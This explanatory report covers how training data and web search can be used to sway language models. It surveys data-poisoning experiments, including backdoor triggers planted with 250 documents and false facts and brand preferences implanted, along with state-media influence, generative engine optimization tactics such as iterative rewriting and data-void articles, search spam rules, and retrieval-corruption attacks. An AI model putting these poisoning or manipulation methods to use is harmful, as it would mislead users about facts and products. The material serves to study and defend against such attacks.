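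A low overall error rate can hide this. Suppose that 5,000 documents in the invented corpus refute the planted claims, and that the filter wrongly flags 40% of them. The corpus loses 2,000 refutations, but the overall error rate is still 1% because those documents are among the 9,980 false positives already counted.

The filter would still improve the balance in this case, from 2.5 refutations for every planted document to 15. But the balance improves only if the filter removes a larger share of the planted documents than of the refutations. If it caught only 30% of the planted documents and still removed 40% of the refutations, the ratio would fall below 2.5.

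## What remains after filtering, and whether it is enough to change a model

A filter that misses some manipulative text is still good enough if what gets through is too little to change the model's answers. Some researchers have measured how much state propaganda remains in finished corpora, and others have measured how much planted text it takes to change a model. They studied different publishers, languages and kinds of text, so combining their results takes some guesswork.

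### State media in a filtered corpus

Li and colleagues made the widest count of state media left in the filtered corpora FineWeb and FineWeb2. They took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates media companies on state funding, ownership and editorial control. A language model suggested the outlets' web addresses and the researchers corrected them by hand, which gave 1,183 addresses in 173 countries. They counted every page on those sites as state media.

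The rise in the controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages, from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, sounds like a flood of propaganda. Multiplying the shares by the size of each crawl gives approximate page counts, and these look quite different:

| Crawl | State media pages in English | From controlled outlets | From independent outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 770,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
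| March 2017 | 1,600,000 | 1,000,000 | 540,000 |
| June 2025 | 370,000 | 350,000 | 21,000 |

Controlled outlets had slightly more pages in the 2025 crawl than in the 2013 one, but far fewer than in 2017. Independent outlets had about 95% fewer pages in 2025 than in 2013.

Li and colleagues attribute this loss to publishers opting out of crawling, which they infer from the page counts rather than the sites' robots.txt files. They concede that changes in the crawl may also affect the trend. They describe a sharp climb from late 2024, but their crawl-by-crawl figures already show a jump from about 70% to 81% around the beginning of 2024, then one from 85% to 91% in early 2025. Opting out is still the most plausible explanation, because it is hard to see what else would remove so many public broadcasters' pages and leave most of the others.

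A blocklist can't repair this imbalance, because it can remove the controlled outlets' pages but can't add the missing independent ones. A developer who wants those has to get them another way, for instance by paying the publishers.

The "controlled" label is also broader than it sounds. The United States supplied more controlled pages in English than Russia (9.2 million against 8.3 million) because State Media Monitor reclassified the parent agency of Voice of America in 2025. Singapore, South Africa and Qatar come next. Russia's pages make up about one in every 3,000 English pages in FineWeb.

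The shares are much higher in some small languages. State media supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, 8.3% of Turkmen and 7.8% of Belarusian, compared with 1.0% of Russian and 0.2% of Chinese. A high share isn't always a sign of propaganda, since public broadcasters with editorial independence account for all the state media in Māori (6.8% of pages) and Scottish Gaelic (6.4%). In Uyghur, however, controlled outlets supply more than half of the state media pages. The corpus has only 166,000 Uyghur pages in total, so a few thousand articles would be a noticeable part of what a model learns from Uyghur text.

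### Text that has left its original site

The list of outlets covers media that governments run or visibly control. Li and colleagues do not mention the Pravda network, and their method misses state articles that unlisted sites have copied. The 0.19% is therefore not an estimate of how much propaganda survives filtering.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched for Chinese state text by its wording instead of its web address. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then looked for long word sequences from these articles in the 189 million Chinese-language documents of CulturaX, a public corpus that its makers had already cleaned and deduplicated.

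About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Pages on football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. These make up about 0.2% of the Chinese documents, the same share that Li and colleagues found by domain. The two teams used different corpora and definitions, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Still, the 12% figure suggests that counting by website can miss most of the text that a state has put into circulation.

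A match shows that a page shares substantial wording with state text, not that the page is propaganda. It could be a foreign newspaper quoting an official statement. But the search also missed any state text outside the two collections. The same method would suit the Pravda network, whose articles are mostly copies, and would give developers a much better idea of the remaining problem than a list of domains.

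Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes several kinds of planted text. Rewriting removed the signal from unnatural text, such as strings of gibberish, but preserved roughly two-thirds of the planted claims. A rewriting model is supposed to keep a page's information, which includes any false claims.

### Whether state media changes a model's answers

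The corpus search was one of six studies by Waight and colleagues. Only one of the other five changed a model's training data, so only that one can show directly that such text changes the model's answers.

In that experiment, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese text, and trained it further on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version got scripted news, another got unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar subjects and dates, and a third got ordinary Chinese web pages. The researchers then trained every version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked it about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a model without the extra Chinese training.

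After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer to a Chinese question was the more favourable one almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The model without the extra training and the one trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The slant also appeared in other languages, most strongly in Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share characters with the training text.

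This is good evidence that scripted news can shift a model, and that the effect isn't just a by-product of learning more Chinese. It is weaker evidence of how far a commercial model has shifted. The scripted articles made up all of the added text, with nothing mixed in to contradict them, and the model learned from them last, when training tends to have the strongest effect. The 80% figure also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. Waight and colleagues list most of these limitations and present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism. They report a replication with Llama 3.1.

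To test whether commercial models had also learned from state text, the researchers collected 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from the scripted and app articles. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. The GPT and Claude models they tested did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. This makes it likely that the text was in the training data, but it doesn't show that the models' answers support what the text says.

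Waight and colleagues have since repeated some of the tests on current models for a companion website. These models completed the phrases much more often than the models in the original study did. They also completed more of the ordinary web phrases, so the rise probably comes from better memorisation and isn't evidence that state media makes up a larger share of training data.

The next two studies asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, which were translated to hide the original language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75% of the time for questions about China, compared with 53% for other questions. When GPT-4o judged its own answers, the figure was 84%. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party produced the same pattern.

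These tests show that the language of the question changes the answer, but they can't explain why. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people who write in English, whether or not the government scripts what they write.

The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. Where the press was less free, models gave more favourable answers about the country in its own language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the two languages, and the local-language answer was sometimes more critical. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. This is a correlation, and the countries differ in many other ways.

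Waight and colleagues argue that state influence on training data best explains all six results together. That seems right, but governments that tightly control the media exert this influence both by publishing their own text and by deleting other people's. A filter can remove the scripted articles but can't restore criticism that a censor deleted before a crawler could collect it, so a model trained on perfectly filtered Chinese text might still be somewhat favourable to the government.

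The language or origin of a model's training text is also not enough, on its own, to predict the model's politics. In *Friend or Foe*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared four open models built on Google's Gemma 3, including one adapted for Ukrainian users and one for Russian users. They asked each model about ten contested narratives, such as the claim that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. They conclude that the mix of training text, the languages it covers and the format of the question matter more than a model's supposed cultural allegiance.

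### Why 250 documents are enough for gibberish

The experiments on Chinese news used thousands of documents, but Souly and colleagues used only 250 to make a model output gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase (the team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute). That doesn't mean 250 articles can plant a claim in a chatbot.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, varying the size of the model, the amount of ordinary text and the number of planted documents. Each planted document began with normal text, followed by a made-up trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. For the largest model, 250 planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers considered an attack successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a standard measure of unpredictability, by more than 50. With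 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

The result was similar for a second behaviour, in which a trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. Success again depended on the number of planted examples and hardly at all on the amount of ordinary text around them.

A made-up trigger appears only in the planted documents, but a claim about the world usually has to compete with other text. Suppose, very crudely, that a model repeated a claim with a probability equal to the claim's share of the relevant documents:

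share = n / (n + N)

Here n is the number of planted documents and N is the number that contradict them. For the trigger, N is zero, so the planted share is 100%. If ten honest pages discuss the town's tap water, the factory's 250 articles make up 96% of the total. But if 100,000 pages contradict a claim, 250 planted ones make up only 0.25%, and the publisher would need another 99,750 to match the number of contradicting pages.

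Models learn which words follow which context rather than literally counting votes like this, so a claim may dominate the answers to one kind of question and be absent from the answers to another. Still, the formula shows why a number measured where N is zero can't be applied to a subject that many people write about. It also shows that alarm about small numbers is most justified in data voids.

Teaching a model a belief is also harder than teaching it to produce gibberish. The gibberish only has to appear when someone types the exact trigger phrase. To change what a chatbot tells people about the water, the planted text has to affect its answers to questions worded in many different ways by people who have never seen the articles. Souly and colleagues say they studied a narrow set of behaviours and that more complex ones may need more data.

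### The dose for a preference

Graf and colleagues studied a case closer to a commercial content farm. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on filtered web text that included short planted passages favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna, for various reasons such as safety or cost. They then compared the probability each model assigned to a sentence that supported the favoured company with the probability it assigned to the same sentence with the names swapped.

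An unbiased model would prefer the planted company about half the time. The table shows how many percentage points planting added to that rate, measured before and after the researchers trained the models to behave as chat assistants. The amounts of planted text are calculated from the size of each training corpus.

| Model | Planted text, in tokens | Share of training text | Shift before chat training | Shift after chat training |
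|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 26,000 | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| | 260,000 | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| | 2.6 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million parameters | 280,000 | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| | 2.8 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| | 28 million | 0.1% | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 520,000 | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| | 5.2 million | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| | 52 million | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

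Before chat training, the shift depended more on the amount of planted text than on its share of the training data. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, and 280,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1, although the larger model was trained on eleven times as much other text. This resembles the result for gibberish and is evidence against the idea that ordinary text dilutes a planted preference in proportion to its volume.

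However, the test may have made dilution hard to see. Its questions closely resembled the planted passages, which were short questions and answers comparing the same two companies, Boeing and Airbus. Many web pages mention these companies, but few take that form. The planted passages may therefore have been almost the only examples of what follows such a question, so the format may have worked a little like a trigger.

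Nobody can tell from models this small whether the shift depends on the text's share of the training data or on its absolute amount, and the difference matters a great deal for a real corpus. FineWeb's English part has about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 300 times as many as the largest of these models was trained on. If the share matters, the same shift would take about 150,000 articles the length of the factory's (150 million tokens, or 0.001% of FineWeb), but if the absolute amount matters, a few hundred might be enough.

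*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites work on both sides of this question. One recent proposal makes a model's loss depend on the fraction of its training data that is planted, while Souly and colleagues argue that the number of planted documents needed to poison a model is nearly constant. The paper's subtitle, *Regime-Dependent Scaling Exponents*, suggests that the answer may well depend on the circumstances.

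### The dose for a false fact

*Believe It or Not (2025)* describes an attempt to plant specific false facts in language models. The researchers trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 synthetic documents, each about 500 tokens long, that presented a false fact as true. They then used open-ended and multiple-choice questions to check whether the models answered as if it were true.

Models typically began to accept planted falsehoods at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, which is 8 to 40 times the number that was enough for gibberish. At 10,000, they accepted the more plausible falsehoods to a high degree, but the most outrageous ones needed more documents. When the researchers kept total training constant, they could replace many of the documents with repetitions of a smaller set and still plant the plausible falsehoods. For the outrageous ones, using fewer different documents made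 the training less effective.

A publisher on the open web is less likely to change a model than these researchers were. They chose every document and fed it directly to the model, whereas a content farm's documents must get through a crawler's random selection and the filters, then compete with everything else in the corpus.

The Pravda network's 3.7 million articles would exceed every dose in these experiments if they all survived filtering and made the same point, but they are spread over dozens of languages and a huge number of stories. After a corpus builder removes duplicates, a single story might survive as a few dozen translations, plus repeated copies if the builder deduplicates each crawl separately. That is probably too few to make a model assert that there are 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, unless hardly anyone else has written about them.

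A general slant in a model's answers is a more plausible result than a specific falsehood. Thousands of different stories can all suggest that Germany is collapsing or that Russia is winning, and near-duplicate removal will keep them because the texts differ. Waight and colleagues found this kind of change in how favourable a model's answers were. They suggest that institutions have the most influence when they produce a critical mass of text, phrase their main ideas consistently, and write in a language that few others use. Institutions can do this without bad intentions, and a small additional study of vaccine schedules in 59 countries found signs that public health authorities influence models too.

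### Whether later training removes planted text

After learning from the corpus, a commercial model goes through further training, often called post-training. The developer trains it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then usually on judgements about which of two answers is better. Post-training includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, for example. Planted text matters less if these steps remove its effects.

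In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, fine-tuning on chat and safety examples that contained no planted text removed most of the shift that planted text had caused in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. At the lower doses, the smallest kept about 60% and the two largest kept roughly 14% to 21%. The remaining shift in the two largest was about three points at most, which may be partly chance because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept no measurable shift when the planted passages had no labels such as "Q" and "A" to make them look like a conversation.

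This is encouraging for defenders, because unlabelled text is closest to what a content farm would publish. But the researchers tested the fine-tuned models only in chat format, so the preference may still affect other uses, such as completing a half-written article. It is also unclear whether the decline with size continues in models hundreds of times larger.

The slant that Waight and colleagues produced did survive fine-tuning. They trained on English instructions after the Chinese news, and the answers remained favourable to the Chinese government. Several differences from Graf and colleagues' study could explain this. Waight and colleagues used only scripted articles in the stage before fine-tuning, and their instructions were in a different language from most of the test questions, though they tried Chinese instructions too, as one of several further checks. They also measured the attitude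 of whole answers, while Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two sentences.

Souly and colleagues call the evidence on whether triggers survive post-training inconclusive, and they didn't put their own models through a realistic version of it. They cite an experiment in which triggers that made models produce gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred answers, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In another experiment, hidden behaviours were more likely to survive in larger models, but those researchers had planted them after the initial training. In Souly and colleagues' own tests, continued training on clean text weakened a trigger that made the model switch to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the planted examples, but they had too few cases to say why.

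The commercial models that Waight and colleagues questioned gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, even after their developers' full post-training. The current models that the team tested later did the same. Ordinary post-training has not removed the difference, whatever its cause. There is little reason to expect it to, because training a model to refuse requests for weapons and to answer politely does not correct what the model learned about China's parliament or a small town's water.

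## Generative engine optimization and the search engines' spam rules

Text that a corpus builder has filtered out of the training data can still reach users through search. For that to happen, a publisher has to get a page found and cited, and marketers sell help with this, known as generative engine optimization (GEO). In China alone, the GEO market grew by 67% in 2025 to 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion), according to an estimate by the research firm iiMedia in Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. Demos has warned that states can use the same methods. Search companies' main defence is their spam rules, which separate acceptable optimization from abuse.

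### What practitioners do

The mildest methods change how a page presents its information, such as by putting a direct answer near the top, adding statistics and quotations, or naming sources. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026), the most common advice is to add blocks of frequently asked questions, summary boxes, author details and structured data (labels in a page's code that describe its contents to software).

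Other methods create praise that looks independent. For example, a company can publish a list of the best firms in its field and put itself first. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reports that by May 2025, practitioners had noticed that Google's AI-written search summaries cited such lists as authorities, even when the list was on the top-ranked company's own website. Lily Ray, an executive at the marketing agency Amsive, called the tactic "remarkably simple".

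Some GEO companies also run content farms. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that they post large volumes of promotional articles on major platforms, and that paying clients can get almost any product featured prominently in chatbots' answers.

### What happens when researchers test these methods

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) named generative engine optimization in *GEO*. They rewrote web pages in nine ways, such as adding statistics or making the tone more authoritative, and tested the rewrites on 10,000 queries with a system that resembled Microsoft's early AI search, according to Search Engine Land's *Generative Engine Optimization framework introduced in new research*. They reported that such methods can raise a source's visibility by up to 40%, and singled out citations, quotations and statistics as effective.

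Their main measure was the share of the answer's words that dealt with the source, so a 40% relative gain would lift a source from, say, 20% of an answer to 28%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, rejects the 40% as a general claim because it is the highest relative gain on one measure in one configuration. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) adds that the original results had no confidence intervals. It measured websites' share of citations in OpenAI's search and found intervals that were commonly five to seven percentage points wide, so a small improvement could easily be chance.

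Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested similar methods on more varied material in *C-SEO Bench*, using over 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents from six areas. They gave a model several documents and checked whether rewriting one made the model cite it earlier. With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and area produced a statistically significant improvement. The table shows the average number of places a document gained in three of the areas.

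| Change | Retail products | Web questions | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add statistics | −0.07 | −0.53 | −0.80 |
| Add citations | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.15 |
| Add quotations | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| Put a summary at the top | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Leave the text alone and move it to the best position in the model's input | 2.77 | 0.87 | 1.54 |

Adding statistics made matters worse. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can write more about a source without citing it any earlier. But Puerto and colleagues' result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to be the first recommendation. Their last row also shows that the order in which the model receives the documents matters far more than their style, and the search system decides that order.

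The gains also shrank as the same method was applied to more of the competing documents, partly because one document can move up a list only if another moves down.

The newest test, *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses real web pages. The researchers invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product, all with the same specifications. One version had a plain description and reviews, and the other five had their text rewritten, each with a different GEO method. The researchers then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the six links and asked which product was best.

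The version written by a method called CORE came first for 76% of the brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with the 17% expected by chance. None of the other four methods came first more than about 11% of the time on any of the three chatbots. CORE revises the text repeatedly, using models' rankings as feedback, and the researchers had let it learn from ChatGPT's rankings before the final test.

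Even CORE's success was erratic. Any two chatbots agreed on the winner for only about half to two-thirds of the brands. In runs with equal prices, CORE won 82.5% of the time on Gemini when the links were in random order, but less than 30% in each of two fixed orders, one the reverse of the other. Something besides link order probably changed between the Gemini runs, because order alone should have put the random-order result between the other two, as it did on ChatGPT.

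Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text without web access, usually preferred the plain version or a different rewrite and ranked CORE's version last on average. An older Claude model had also resisted the methods in the test by Puerto and colleagues. Neither team explains why.

Kong and colleagues also checked whether the product specifications supported the numbers in each rewritten description. All 80 descriptions with added statistics failed this check, partly because the instructions for that method permit hypothetical data. One description included an "18% improvement in heat retention" that the specifications did not mention. A business that automates this method may publish false claims about its own products.

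Because the experiment gave the chatbots the links, it couldn't show whether they would have found the pages themselves. Chen and Koudas studied that step. Over 90 days, they collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about home internet providers and specialist business software. In the larger home-internet set, pages with an FAQ block received 18% more citations than pages without one. But the advantage disappeared when they compared pages within the same website. Heavily cited websites use FAQ blocks more often, which had made the blocks look effective. The advantages of summary boxes, author details and structured data also disappeared in this comparison.

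A page did receive more citations if its title or one of its paragraphs closely matched the meaning of users' questions. A one-standard-deviation increase in either match went with about 15% more citations. But how often ChatGPT's own search retrieved a page explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while all the page features together explained 2.8%. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because ChatGPT cited only pages that its search had returned, and a page's content affects whether the search returns it. Chen and Koudas also used small models through the companies' programming interfaces, and consumer chatbots may behave differently.

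So the usual stylistic tricks seem to help little, at least when a page competes with many others. Publishers gain more by appearing in the search results, which is easiest when few other pages answer the question.

### One article about hot dogs

Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, demonstrated the easiest case in February 2026. He posted an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their hot-dog eating, put himself first, and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim when asked about the subject, though Claude did not. The other chatbots sometimes flagged the article as a possible joke, so Germain added a statement that it was not satire, and for a while they treated it as more serious.

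Nobody else had written about competitive eating among technology journalists, so the question was a data void. The test shows that two of the most widely used AI systems would accept an uncorroborated claim from a single web page, and that an assurance without evidence from the page's author could make them more likely to accept it.

It doesn't show that one article can change a chatbot's answer about vaccines or the war in Ukraine, where many other pages would contradict the article and the chatbot may be more cautious than with trivia. One test also doesn't establish that Claude is generally immune.

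Caixin Global (2026) describes a slightly harder test by China Central Television. An industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible specifications and used special software to generate more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked it highly. Because the invented wristband had to compete with real ones, this is better evidence than the hot dog example that planted text can beat genuine alternatives. But the wristband didn't exist, so its specifications were a data void, with no real reviews to contradict the fake articles.

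Many commercial questions are like this. Running shoes have plenty of independent reviews, but perhaps nobody independent has compared payroll software for dental practices in Leeds. If a software company publishes that comparison and ranks itself first, a chatbot may find no other comparison to draw on.

### Google's spam policies

On 15 May 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses in Google Search as an example of spam in the opening of its spam policies. The policies already defined spam as techniques that "deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently". AI-generated responses include AI Overviews, which are summaries shown above ordinary results, and AI Mode, which answers the whole query with generated text. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reports that Google made the change to clarify that the policies apply to all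 of Search.

Google calls this a clarification, and PPC Land agrees that it introduced no new rules. Of the practices that Google lists, three matter most here:

| Rule | What Google prohibits | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled content abuse | Generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with little or no value to users | Large sites whose pages are useful, including pages written with AI |
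| Site reputation policy (formerly "site reputation abuse") | Putting a third party's material on a website mainly to benefit from that site's standing in search | Syndicated news, forum posts, opinion pieces, and advertorials meant for the site's own readers |
| Cloaking | Showing search engines and people different content in order to manipulate rankings and mislead users | Paywalled articles, if Google sees what a subscriber would see |

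The rule on scaled content fits the Pravda network well. Google's examples include copying feeds to generate many pages, translating the copies, and creating several sites to hide the scale of an operation. The rule would also cover the factory's thousand versions of the water article, including the complete rewrites that near-duplicate removal misses.

The site reputation policy is relevant to articles planted in respectable outlets, such as those the Council of the EU accuses a Russian intelligence officer of commissioning. Google's reviewers consider whether the material matches the rest of the site in design and quality, whether anyone takes responsibility for it, and whether near-identical text appears elsewhere. Using these signs, reviewers can spot casino advertising on a medical website more easily than a political article written for one newspaper.

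The policy is also weakest in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), where Google now only treats the offending pages as separate from the host site, so that over time they rank on their own merits. Elsewhere, Google may penalise them. The European Commission had opened an investigation into the policy in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

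Some site owners keep a simplified copy of their pages for AI crawlers. PPC Land reports that Google and Bing both warned in February 2026 that this counts as cloaking. But Google's written definition of cloaking requires an intent to mislead users, so an accurate plain-text copy would be a borderline case.

### Detection and penalties

Google detects violations with automated systems, mainly SpamBrain, and sometimes with human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action. The public can also report sites. An offending site may rank lower or disappear from the results. If its owner keeps trying to evade the rules, for example by opening new sites, Google may remove more of its pages. Under the site reputation policy, Google notifies owners of a penalty and lets them appeal.

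Lowering a page's ranking may not keep it out of AI answers. Google says its AI search features depend on its core ranking systems, which suggests that a demoted page should rarely reach them. But Chen and Koudas found that when Gemini searched with Google, 93% of the pages it cited were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. They tested Gemini through its programming interface, so the result may not apply to AI Overviews. If it does, a page demoted far down the ordinary results could still appear in an AI answer. Removing the page from Google's index would be safer.

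Google has often announced rules before it could enforce them at scale. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced the rules on scaled content and site reputation. According to PPC Land, Google began enforcing the site reputation rule manually in May 2024 and was still developing automated detection in 2025. Detecting artificial links took longer. Google began with manual penalties, added the Penguin algorithm in 2012, and applied SpamBrain to the problem in December 2022.

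Google ran a spam update in March 2026 without disclosing what it targeted, and finished another in June, six weeks after it changed its policies. The timing of the June update doesn't show whether anyone was penalized for manipulating AI answers. A publicly documented penalty for this would be much better evidence of enforcement than the new sentence in the policies.

### Google's guide to doing it properly

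On the day of the change, Google (2026) also announced a guide to optimizing websites for its AI features and reminded publishers that manipulating AI answers was spam.

Google's guide recommends original material that people would find useful. It contrasts "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers", which anyone could write, with a homeowner's account of waiving the inspection and what happened to the sewer line. It also recommends clear organisation, good images and a site that crawlers can read.

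In much of the guide, Google tells publishers what they can ignore. Google Search doesn't use llms.txt files, needs no special structured data for AI answers, and can find the relevant part of a long page without the author splitting it up. Google has an interest in discouraging tricks that exploit its systems, but Chen and Koudas's independent results support some of this advice. They found no benefit from structured data within websites, and they found that ChatGPT's ranking followed the meaning of its queries more closely than their exact words.

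The guide also extends the rule on scaled content to cover writing a separate page for every way someone might word a question, if the main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. This restricts matching pages to the questions people ask, the one kind of page optimization that Chen and Koudas found to work. A clinic can have a page on whether a root canal hurts, but publishing fifty pages on variations of that question, such as whether it hurts much or hurts afterwards, would probably violate the policy.

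It is less clear whether the spam rules cover paid praise. PPC Land lists "inauthentic mentions" among the practices that the spam policies prohibit, but Google discusses them in the guide, where it says only that seeking them "isn't as helpful as it might seem". Ray asked whether the passage covers companies that pay for mentions or trade them with each other, which the guide doesn't specify. The separate rule on link spam applies if the payment buys a link meant to improve rankings, but a company can pay for a mention without a link.

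This uncertainty comes from the word "manipulate", which Google never defines. Search Engine Roundtable initially suggested that all the tips for getting a brand into AI Overviews might now break the rules. Read literally, the word could cover any deliberate attempt to appear in an answer, including those that Google's own guide encourages. Google also reserves the right to act against spam practices it hasn't listed. A broad rule lets the company respond quickly to new tricks, but publishers who want to comply have to guess which kinds of persuasion Google counts as manipulation.

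### Bing and ChatGPT

Microsoft accepts GEO by name. Its *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web* describes GEO as understanding how content takes part in AI-driven experiences. In February 2026, the company rewrote its guidelines for site owners to cover answers from its Copilot assistant as well as Bing's search results. According to Search Engine Journal, the guidelines advise publishers to state facts directly, limit each page to one topic, and put essential information near the top.

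The same document expands the old rule against keyword stuffing (cramming a page with search terms) to cover "artificially engineered language", which includes text designed to trigger citations or AI responses. This is hard to reconcile with the advice, because a publisher who moves the key fact to the first paragraph so that Copilot will cite it has designed the text to trigger a citation. Presumably Microsoft objects only to text that reads unnaturally or is of no use to readers, but its wording is even less precise than Google's.

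Microsoft has also relaxed its rules on automation. Its old guidelines called all machine-generated content malicious, while the new ones say that Bing may leave out large amounts of content produced without oversight or editorial review. Google takes a similar view in its guidance on AI-written pages, objecting to the publication of many pages that add no value. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* notes that sites that break Bing's guidelines risk demotion or removal from its results.

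These rules may do little to protect people who use ChatGPT. Chen and Koudas sent their questions to the model again and recorded the pages it retrieved. For the same queries, 97% of those pages were missing from Google's top 50 results and 99% from Bing's top 30, though about half came from websites that appeared in Google's top 50. ChatGPT's search evidently selects pages differently from Google and Bing, so a page they have demoted could still reach ChatGPT users. Those users depend on whatever spam filtering OpenAI and its search suppliers apply.

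### Paid GEO in China

The wristband demonstration was part of an annual consumer-rights broadcast on 15 March 2026, which exposed companies that sell GEO services. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that regulators and experts afterwards warned of "AI data poisoning". These campaigns almost certainly work through search, so they aren't data poisoning in the strict sense.

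GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, a note on a lawyers' blog, interprets the broadcast as a sign of new attention from regulators. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026) says that authorities, the China Advertising Association and platforms such as Xiaohongshu are starting to set standards and take enforcement action. The OECD summary is AI-generated and names no GEO company that has been punished, so it is weak evidence of a crackdown on the sellers.

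China's response, unlike Google's, targets the businesses behind a campaign. A search company can demote a page, but it can't stop the firm that sold the campaign from starting again on other sites. A regulator could fine the seller or the client for false advertising, regardless of which chatbot repeated the claim.

### What makes a page spam

Google and Microsoft both advise publishers on how to appear in AI answers, so trying to influence those answers doesn't by itself make a page spam. Google's specific spam rules combine a bad purpose with something that reviewers or software can observe. For scaled content, they can observe the number of pages and how little each one offers a reader. For cloaking, they can observe a difference between what people and crawlers receive. For site reputation abuse, they can observe material that doesn't belong on the site hosting it.

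Purpose still matters, because the rules refer to a publisher's "primary purpose" or to content placed "mainly" for its effect on rankings. But Google has to infer motives from the pages, so a sincere campaigner and a cynical one who publish the same pages in the same way would look alike.

Google's spam rules depend little on accuracy. Google does prohibit scams that rely on false information about a business, but its rule on scaled content applies to true and false pages alike. A thousand accurate articles that add nothing for readers would break it. Germain's article was entirely false, but none of the three rules in the table covers it, because it was a single page on his own site and showed people and crawlers the same text. The general ban on deceiving users does cover it, but Google's systems would first have to detect that the article was false.

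## What a chatbot can do with the pages it retrieves

Suppose the town's tap water does contain lead, and a resident asks a chatbot whether it is safe to drink. The chatbot's search returns ten pages, some of which are versions of the factory's reassuring article. Blocklists and spam rules have failed to stop these versions, so protecting the resident now depends on how the chatbot uses the ten pages.

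The simplest systems put all the retrieved text into the model's context together, so a single planted page can determine the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, planted one false page among the top ten Google results for each test question. Mistral 7B, a small open model, then gave the planted answer to 80% of questions in a set about current events and 37% in a more general set.

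*RAGStress* (2026), a newer test, reports that five models answered almost perfectly from clean pages, but their results varied widely when the pages contained errors. False facts and contradictions did far more damage than mistyped numbers or irrelevant text, and moderate contradictions could do more harm than obvious ones. A model's accuracy without retrieval didn't reliably predict how well it handled these errors, so developers can't assume that a more knowledgeable model is safer.

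### Answering from each page separately

Xiang and colleagues' defence, RobustRAG, stops a planted page from affecting what the model makes of the other pages (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved text). In its basic form, it works like this:

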